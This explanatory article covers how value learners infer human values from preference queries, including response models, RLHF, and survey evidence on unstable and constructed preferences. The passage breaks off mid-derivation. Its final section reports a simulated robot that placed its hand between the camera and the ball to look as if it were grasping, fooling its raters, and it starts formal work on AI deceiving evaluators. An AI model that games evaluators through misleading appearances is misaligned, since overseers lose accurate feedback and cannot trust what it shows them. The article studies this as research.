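# Can answers to preference questions teach an AI system the wrong values?

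## How a learning system infers values from answers

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system, called a value learner, infers what people value from evidence and then acts on the result. Almost anything people do can serve as evidence, but much of the field relies on having the system ask a person which of two options is better. Such a question is a preference query, a term that also covers requests to choose among several options or to rate them. The person who answers is the respondent.

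Researchers usually represent a person's values as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. They call it a reward function when it scores an agent's states or actions. The learner cannot observe this function directly, so it infers the function from the person's answers and an assumption about how the function produces them.

### Why not write the values down?

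Programmers could state the goal themselves, as they do for a chess program. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a much more capable machine whose goal is to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming it. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The paper also discusses a 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, and then have a machine bring about as much of what it recognises as possible. The machine would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. If a programmer forbids puppets, the machine's next-best option may be to drug people, and if drugs are forbidden too, it may be to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, because the machine is still maximising the same score.

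The difficulty also arises in everyday tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and demonstrating the task by steering the robot's joints by hand may be just as hard. But most people can recognise a good result. Soares draws the comparison with image recognition, where nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it from labelled examples.

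Training on rated examples brings back some of the problems it was meant to solve. If the examples show happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but include no puppets, the simplest pattern that fits them may still give puppets high ratings. Soares concludes that a safe learner would have to notice which questions its data don't settle and ask its operators about them.

### From question to action

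*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates preference queries with a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The respondent preferred the second answer, and the comparison records only that preference. The second answer was more accurate, more cautious and longer, so the choice alone does not show which of these qualities mattered to the respondent.

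A value learner starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It then repeatedly chooses a query, receives an answer, updates the probabilities, and acts on them, typically by taking the action with the highest expected utility across the candidates.

Christiano and colleagues built a large working version for Atari games and simulated robots, using neural networks instead of an explicit list of candidates. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and typically took three to five seconds to compare them. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the database. One network learned from the comparisons to predict reward. Another learned behaviour that scored well on the predicted reward, and this behaviour supplied new clips to compare. About an hour of human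 feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The choice of query matters because people's time is limited. If all the candidate utility functions predict the same answer, the learner gains nothing by asking. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of the answers and sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They describe this as a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. Ideally, they write, a learner would choose the query with the highest expected value of information, meaning the one whose answer is expected to most improve its later decisions. Disagreement among candidates is a poor substitute if most of it concerns trivia. Soares imagines a learner that spends one week asking about wind patterns and a second asking about differences in elevation before it asks whether happy-looking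 creatures need brains.

### The response model

To update on an answer, the learner needs to know how probable that answer would be if a given utility function were the respondent's own. The response model supplies that probability. The standard one is:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

P is the probability that the respondent picks option A over option B. The function u is the respondent's utility function, so u(A) − u(B) is how much better the respondent considers A than B. The expression exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter b, which is zero or larger, measures how reliably choices follow utility. At b = 0, the respondent picks either option with probability 0.5. As b grows, the respondent becomes nearly certain to pick the better option, even when the difference in utility is small. With b = 1, the probability of picking the better option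 is 0.73 for a gap of one unit, 0.88 for two units and 0.98 for four.

Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea beyond comparisons and models many kinds of human feedback as choices whose probability rises exponentially with reward.

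Only the difference between utilities enters the formula. Adding ten to every utility changes no prediction, so answers can reveal how far apart two outcomes are but not their absolute utilities. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every utility and halving b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A large estimated gap may therefore reflect a strong preference or just a consistent respondent. Researchers call values identifiable if, given the response model, enough answers would single them out from all alternatives. Under this model, differences in utility are identifiable if b is fixed and the queries link the options to one another.

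The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only differences between those numbers matter, and answers about different pairs are independent of one another and of who gives them. Real answers often violate these assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting the model then yields the closest match to the observed choice frequencies that any utility function can provide. That match can be poor. Suppose respondents pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each time in 70 per cent of cases, and each pair comes up equally often. The best fit gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts an even split on every pair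 instead of 70 to 30. The model can still be used as a local approximation to a more complex process, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it.

### Two learners and a contradiction

A small example shows how the response model affects what a learner infers from an answer. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses and considers no others. The respondent prefers A by 2 units under the pro-A hypothesis and B by 2 units under the pro-B hypothesis. Let b = 1.

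The respondent answers "A". The probability of this answer was 0.88 under the pro-A hypothesis and 0.12 under the pro-B hypothesis. Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability, 0.5, by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. The products are 0.44 and 0.06, so the pro-A hypothesis now has a probability of 0.88.

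A face-value learner uses a different response model, which assumes that every answer is correct. It therefore assigns the answer "A" zero probability under the pro-B hypothesis, so when it receives that answer, it raises the probability of the pro-A hypothesis to 1.

If the respondent is asked the same question again and answers "B", the two answers cancel exactly for the probabilistic learner. The face-value learner, which has already ruled out the pro-B hypothesis, must now rule out the pro-A hypothesis too. Every product in Bayes' rule is then zero, so the products can't be rescaled to sum to one.

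| Probability of the pro-A hypothesis | Probabilistic learner | Face-value learner |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After "A" | 0.88 | 1 |
| After "A", then "B" | 0.50 | none: no hypothesis is left |

A programmer can fix the face-value learner with an extra rule, such as keeping only the latest answer. But any such rule assumes something about when people answer wrongly, which the original response model left out. The standard formula becomes the face-value learner as b goes to infinity, and any finite b avoids the collapse. At b = 5, a single "A" raises the probability of the pro-A hypothesis to 0.99995, and a single "B" after that still brings it back to one half.

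The learners can choose differently well before the respondent gives contradictory answers. Suppose a compromise option is 0.2 units worse than the respondent's favourite, whether that is A or B. After the first "A", the probabilistic learner still assigns a 12 per cent chance to A being 2 units worse than B. Choosing A therefore has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.2 for the compromise, so it chooses the compromise. The face-value learner assigns no chance to A being worse, so it chooses A.

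The probabilistic learner is also limited by its list of hypotheses. If the list also includes indifference, with the same starting probability as the other two hypotheses, then indifference has the highest probability, 0.54, after the respondent answers "A" and then "B". Without it, the learner can only treat one of the two strong preferences as real and cannot determine which.

### Evidence and stipulation

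The probabilistic learner treats an answer as evidence that is more likely under some hypotheses than under others and that later observations can outweigh. The face-value learner assumes the answer is true, so "the respondent prefers A" becomes a fixed premise.

Assuming that answers contain no errors is harmless in some settings. Christiano and colleagues ran part of their experiments with a program in place of the human respondent, and its preferences matched the task's true score exactly. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) have a person question a robot. They assume that the robot is perfectly rational, so its preferences place exact constraints on its reward function, and a short test can prove that its values match the person's. If the same logic were applied to a human's answers, a single mistake would permanently rule out the correct reward function.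 Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more direct techniques exist for a reliable source of answers, while the Bradley–Terry model can accommodate a noisy one.

Even a learner that treats answers as evidence depends on a response model that somebody chose. The essay *value learners and wireheading* explains that the learner's built-in probability distribution over utility functions determines which observations can change its goals. In the example above, no sequence of answers could have led the learner to revise b. Designers can relax this constraint by having the learner estimate b as well. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does so and finds that setting b too high is particularly harmful.

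### The main present use

Most preference queries today serve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that a second model, the reward model, predicts people will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and trained the reward model on them, using the standard formula with b = 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation, because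 without that penalty the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside newer methods, which take rewards from automatic checks in mathematics and coding or from written rubrics that another model applies. But human comparisons remain in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material.

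### What must hold for an answer to reveal values

A learner can infer what someone values from their answer only if the person has a relevant preference, the answer expresses it, and the learner interprets the answer correctly.

A respondent may have no preference to report. The contractors who compared video clips could say so, but respondents given only two buttons have to choose one, and people sometimes form a preference on the spot based on whatever the question draws their attention to. The preference may also belong to the wrong person. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors might misjudge what customers wanted. They describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim to have captured "human values"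 more broadly.

People with a clear preference can still give an answer that doesn't express it because they rushed, misunderstood the options, or followed instructions that asked for something else. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what it really cared about. A conscientious contractor comparing the same two responses could have chosen one under the training instructions and the other under the evaluation instructions without any change in values.

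Finally, the learner has to infer the preference from the answer, which requires a response model that matches how people actually answer. A mismatch is called misspecification. In the PRISM case, a learner could infer that the respondent prefers accuracy or that the respondent prefers long answers, and it would behave very differently in each case. More observation does not always settle such questions, because it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone which parts of it express values and which are mistakes.

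Answers can contain two kinds of mistake. The first, random error, favours no option, so its effect on a ranking shrinks as answers accumulate. The standard formula already allows for some random error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for more by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the respondent answers at random, reasoning that people occasionally slip even when the choice is obvious. The amount of random error in real data is hard to estimate from disagreement between respondents. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but their disagreements included both slips and differences of opinion.

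Systematic errors bias answers in a consistent direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the examples of a rater who prefers a longer response because it appears more helpful and one who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters share such a habit, a learner that assumes all errors are random will treat it as one of their values, and collecting more of their answers will only make the learner more certain of that mistake.

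## Answers given without a settled preference

Someone who answers a preference question may have had no preference before being asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking people the same thing twice, or in two different ways, and comparing the answers. If people are reporting a preference they already had, their two answers should usually agree.

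### Opinions that do not last

In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times on a typical question. If everyone had tossed a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Six people with fixed views and 14 who guess would, for example, produce 13 matching answers, because half of the guessers would repeat themselves by chance.

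Converse was testing the more charitable idea that ordinary people hold unusual combinations of views that make sense to them. In that case, each person's answers should have been stable across interviews, even if nobody else shared the combination. He also tried an extreme model in which everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. The model could fit some of the data.

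Stability depended heavily on the topic. Party loyalties were much more stable than any policy opinions. Views on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs were fairly stable, and views on foreign aid less so. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and utilities, a subject Converse thought many respondents had never considered before the interview. He estimated that members of Congress would repeat their positions about 18 times in 20, but he based this on their voting records, not on repeated interviews.

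An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply survey research on non-attitudes to RLHF. They cite studies in which people without an opinion answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the results. A preference query with only two buttons similarly encourages people to answer when they have no preference.

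### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Simple decisions about money can also produce inconsistent answers, though of a different kind from non-attitudes on remote subjects like utilities policy. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this using pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One bet was safer, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other had a bigger prize, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

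In the first experiment, 173 male students picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. According to utility theory, the same values produce both responses, so people should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the students asked more for the bet with the bigger prize every time they had chosen the safer one.

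| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Stakes and type of price | imaginary, selling | imaginary, buying | real, selling |
| Choices that favoured the safer bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Pairs in which the bigger-prize bet got the higher price | 88% | 61% | 70% |
| After choosing the safer bet, priced the other higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| After choosing the bigger-prize bet, priced the other higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

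Indifference doesn't explain this. The students in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safer bet and later contradicted themselves, their ratings averaged 3.10, compared with 3.06 when they were consistent.

Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. In the third experiment, the respondents played the bets for money. They went through every pair three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices and invited them to change their minds. Under the pricing rules, their best strategy was to state exactly what a bet was worth to them, and the experimenter explained why at length. People still reversed in more than half of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the study with patrons of a Las Vegas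 casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals there too, including for bets that lose money on average.

They favour the explanation that the two tasks lead people to think differently. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but they don't adjust enough. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. As the ratio of the larger prize to the smaller one rose, more people put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had practically no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with the number of people who chose the safer bet, but had no comparable effect on prices.

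A value learner could reasonably use either question. In the first experiment, it would infer that the students were almost evenly split if it asked for choices, but that nearly all of them preferred the bigger prize if it asked for prices.

### Wording and the order of thoughts

Psychologists say a preference is constructed when someone forms it while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. Unlike a non-attitude, it reflects things the respondent really cares about. For example, a respondent choosing between gambles cares about both the prizes and the odds but hasn't settled how to trade one against the other, so the choice depends on which the question makes more salient.

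Wording can change people's answers without changing the facts. The standard reference is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite it for the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

According to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, people work out a preference by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as why they should own an object and why they shouldn't. The first question brings up the most reasons, partly because those reasons make the opposing ones harder to recall. The same person, with the same memories and tastes, can therefore reach a different preference if the questions come in a different order.

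Johnson and colleagues applied this to the old puzzle of why people ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They had people list their thoughts while setting a price, and scored each list from 1 (every reason for a high price came first) to −1 (they all came last). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the experimenters told people to start with the question they would normally consider second, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or vanished. This is stronger evidence than the lists alone, because people could have made up the listed reasons to justify prices they had already chosen.

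### Preferences that people hide

A respondent can also have a clear preference and report a different one. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran named this "preference falsification" when people do it because of perceived social pressure. It goes further than keeping quiet, because the person expresses a preference they do not have. It also differs from tactical voting in a secret ballot, where nobody is watching.

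In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of misrepresenting their views against the social rewards, which grow as more people publicly take the same side. A policy that most people privately dislike can therefore look popular for years. If a few people speak out, others find it safer to join them, and public support can collapse quickly even though hardly anyone's private view has changed. Here, one person's answer depends on what others say, which violates the standard response model's assumption that answers are independent.

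Asking again doesn't help if the pressure stays the same, because a respondent who is hiding a view has the same reason to hide it again. Survey researchers change the conditions instead. In a list experiment, they show one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus one sensitive statement, and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to admit to it. Because the method doesn't reveal what any one respondent thinks, it is of limited use to a learner that serves individuals.

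### Inconsistent ratings in training data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in the kind of ratings that RLHF uses. Most preference datasets can't reveal it because each person rates an item only once. They found two that could: PRISM, whose participants scored language models' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

To find near-repeats, they used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In PRISM, they kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9. For PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice, they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores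 differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores.

By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. Both numbers include differences that may be sensible. The model gave identical replies in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs, and people may well score different replies differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

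An appendix reports a conflict rate of about 55 per cent in a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. We can infer little about instability from this rate. It hardly changes when the similarity threshold rises from 0.6 to 1, although closer matches should produce fewer conflicts if people were reacting to differences between prompts. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably compare a good reply with a bad one.

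The strictest test used only cases with the same prompt, reply and model. That left 44 inconsistent pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers sorted these pairs into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
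| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact is a score that probably reflects confusion or inattention. In the table's example, the low score fits an obvious failure, and the person seems not to have read the reply when they gave the 47.

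These proportions are weak evidence of how common each category is, because there are only 44 cases and the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. The sorting also relied on judgement about the content. The researchers classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores, so the link between topic and category is partly a product of the method. The greeting may have appeared at different points in a conversation or next to better and worse alternatives. Even so, when the same ten or so words get scores from 10 to 100, any one of those scores is nearly useless as a measure of what the person values.

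The PluriHarms pairs test framing. One prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise its reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. PluriHarms treats the two requests as identical, but a single researcher made that judgement, and a reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for misguided engineering. It is harder to defend giving 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version of the same scene, as one person did.

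### Does the inconsistency change what a model would learn?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers differ from stable ones in one direction. Averaging would cancel out the differences only if they were evenly scattered. For each person, the researchers measured how much harm scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen scores from the same person. People with a below-median ratio, whom they count as consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did.

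They then simulated small panels. For each prompt they drew five raters and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

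The ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, so it goes up when the person answers erratically but also when they carefully separate mild cases from serious ones. Some of the raters treated as inconsistent may have been more discriminating. The simulation also had no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many labels flip just because the pool is different. It does establish that the choice of raters matters a good deal when panels are small, but not that the filtered labels are closer to people's values. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, since nobody trained one to find out.

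A company also could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

### What consistency checks miss

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for anyone who collects preference data:

- Repeat some items later, to find non-attitudes.
- Reword some items without changing their meaning, to find constructed preferences.
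- Swap the order of the options, to find people who just pick the first acceptable one.
- Ask several questions about the same value, to see whether the person takes a coherent position.

The cheapest version repeats 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. Repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats alone don't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, because both produce unstable scores. Adding reworded items helps, but writing them takes skill because a small change in wording can easily change the request.

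All four checks miss a respondent who consistently answers a different question from the one the designers had in mind. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, as will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Such differences may be common. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Finding these differences takes interviews, or statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in different groups. A learner that pools the answers without such tests will treat a difference in vocabulary as a disagreement about values.

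A stable preference for one reply over another may also have little to do with values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked at PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics, where values should matter most. They used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their preferences, and people could give more than one. Only 11.4 per cent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, compared with 55.7 per cent for helpfulness and 29.5 per cent for factual accuracy.

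If values were driving these choices, people should mention them more often when the two replies differ more in the values they express. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into four groups by that difference. From most to least similar, the share that mentioned values was 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent, rising once and then falling. The 11.4 per cent figure probably understates the role of values, because people don't always know or state their reasons, and caring about accuracy is arguably a value in itself. But a reward model trained on these choices would mostly learn what makes a reply useful, and little about which side of a moral question the respondent is on.

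The same paper presents Re³Culture, a dataset that collects the reasons directly from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants rank the values that bear on a situation and then write a response to it. In one example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A learner given only their shared conclusion could not predict where they would disagree, for instance over a true report that might cause panic.

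### Could varying answers just be weak preferences?

Defenders of the standard approach can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that people's answers can be informative without being identical every time. Someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of cases has a weak preference for A. The standard response model, which is a random-utility model, represents this by putting the utility of A about 1.1 units above that of B when b = 1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, since the variation reflects how the person weighs real considerations.

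The reply works when the variation is random. One pair of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms asked in two ways how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. About 22 per cent of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out and the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, a similar share (24 per cent) gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Asking more people would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely.

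Lichtenstein and Slovic set out a version of the reply that their own data can test. Suppose that a share p of respondents truly prefers the safer bet, that people make mistakes at a rate r when they choose, and that they make mistakes at a rate s when they set prices. Then:

share choosing the safer bet = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

share pricing the safer bet higher = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

As long as people are right more often than wrong, both shares must be on the same side of 50 per cent as p, because mistakes can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. In all three experiments, most choices favoured the safer bet and most prices favoured the other one.

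The majority in the first experiment was only 51 per cent, which could be chance, but a random-utility model with one set of utilities still doesn't explain the results. Since 88 per cent of the prices favoured the bigger prize, at least 88 per cent of people would have to truly prefer it under that model. Their choices could then split evenly only if they chose at random, yet 65 per cent of these students never described a preference as slight. The model can fit the data if it has one set of utilities for choosing and another for pricing, but then it no longer estimates a single set of values behind both.

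Wording can cause a similar problem. Suppose people choose A 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 30 per cent of the time under another. If four-fifths of the questions use the first wording, A wins 78 per cent of the time, and the standard model puts it 1.27 units ahead of B. If four-fifths use the second wording, A wins 42 per cent of the time and comes out 0.32 units behind. People respond to each wording the same way in both cases, so the designer's mix of questions determines which option the learner ranks higher. Adding the wording to the model as a variable would reveal the effect, but the designer would still have to decide which wording to use when the learner acts.

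Someone who has no opinion on a question (a "non-attitude") and guesses will choose A about half the time. Someone who has considered both options and finds them equally good may answer the same way, so a model trained on their answers will rate A and B as equally good for both. This is harmless if the options are two greetings. If they are two ways of running a water supply, the guesses may be mistaken for considered indifference, when the person has never thought about the question and might object strongly after doing so.

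### Discovering values or defining them

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that when choices and prices disagree, the question of which shows what the person really values may not have the kind of answer people expect. The essay compares two uncertainties. One is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has checked, but there either is one or there isn't. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Argentina won officially, but Diego Maradona scored one of its goals with his hand, which the rules forbid. People already know the relevant facts but haven't settled whether "won" means the referee's verdict or a victory within the rules.

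Armstrong thinks human values are usually more like the football match. Researchers tend to write as if people have a true reward function R and a procedure P estimates it. In most cases, he argues, they have only described P, and nobody has shown that R exists. Researchers who believe in R will see a flaw in P as an estimation error and try to make P more accurate. If P is really a definition, they should ask whether it is acceptable, just as a football association might ask whether it can accept a definition of victory that lets players get away with fouls the referee missed. He adds that this question is more useful than asking how accurate P is, even if R exists, because nobody can make a procedure converge on something that nobody has defined.

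The opposing view is that people have fixed underlying values and that answers are imperfect measurements of them. Classical utility theory assumes this, and so does any learner that estimates a single utility function from several kinds of answer. On this view, large prizes inflate the prices people give for bets, and researchers who know this can correct for it. Some evidence fits this view. The Americans in Converse's study kept their party loyalties for years, and 89 per cent of the PluriHarms raters scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other. When an attitude stays the same despite delay and rewording and also predicts what the person does, the simplest explanation is that the person already held it before being asked.

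A more cautious version of this view is that preferences could shift with the question while the values behind them stay the same. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as guiding principles that hold across situations, and preferences as rankings of particular options. Alignment research rarely makes this distinction. The paper cites a review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79 per cent did not define or describe values and 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for them.

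Yao and colleagues tested whether such general values settle particular cases. Their participants filled in a standard questionnaire that ranks ten broad values, including conformity and self-direction. The researchers then checked whether each person's ranking predicted which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. It was right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The order also changed with the topic. On average, people gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law and social justice, and much less weight in questions about their own life choices. The predictions may have been weak partly because a language model had to translate people's own descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's ten categories. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a learner could find out someone's general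 values once and derive their particular preferences from them.

So the answer seems to depend on the subject. If different reasonable ways of asking lead to the same result, it makes sense to say the learner has discovered something. But sometimes, as with the bets, the results differ and careful reflection doesn't reconcile them. A designer who then picks one way of asking is partly deciding what the learner will treat as the person's values. Armstrong's argument is strongest in those cases and much weaker for someone's wish not to be in pain, which hardly depends on how the question is worded.

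Some philosophers and researchers have developed methods that do not need a correct answer to aim at:

- Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms treat some decisions as conventions. If two people want the last biscuit, there may be no fact about whose wish is stronger, because they have no common unit for measuring it. Each has an opinion about how much is at stake for the other, and they take turns adjusting these opinions until they agree. Different starting points could have led to a different agreement.
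- Richard Pettigrew considers people whose values change over their lives. He proposes that a decision should combine the beliefs and utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, with more weight for selves to whom the person is more closely connected.
- Abram Demski describes a process in which AI systems judge one another's proposals for what counts as good judgement. People supply the starting standards, and it is always possible to add another round of review, so no standard is ever final.

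These methods don't assume that people have a fixed set of values to discover, but each requires somebody to make a judgement about values before it can produce one. Pettigrew offers considerations for weighting a person's present and future selves, but no formula. Suppose the present self rates a savings plan at 4 and spending the money at 7, while the future self rates them at 9 and 3. With equal weights, the plan scores 6.5 and spending scores 5. If the present self gets 80 per cent of the weight, spending scores 6.2 and the plan scores 5. Narens and Skyrms's method can settle on an agreement that suits the two people involved and harms everyone else, and Demski's depends on the standards that people put in at the start.

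## Answers based on false or incomplete beliefs

A respondent with settled values can still give a misleading answer if they are wrong about what an option contains. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work on video clips by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case in which people tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The respondents wanted a grasp and sincerely preferred the clips in which they thought they saw one. Asking them again wouldn't have exposed the error, because the same clip would probably have fooled the same person again. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

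### What a learner infers from appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when respondents see only part of what an agent does. The agent passes through a sequence of states, where a state is the complete situation at one moment. Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) of a sequence s is the sum of its rewards. The respondent sees only a sequence of observations o, such as a video or a log file. From these they form a belief B(s | o), the probability that s is what really happened. They judge the observations by the return they expect:

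E(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over every possible sequence s

They choose between two observation sequences, o and o′, according to the standard response model, with expected returns as the utilities. P is the probability that they choose o.

A learner that ignores the respondent's limited view thinks they are comparing G(s) with G(s′). To estimate the difference, it takes the logarithm of the odds of the choice and divides by b:

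(1/b) ln(P / (1 − P)) = E(o) − E(o′)

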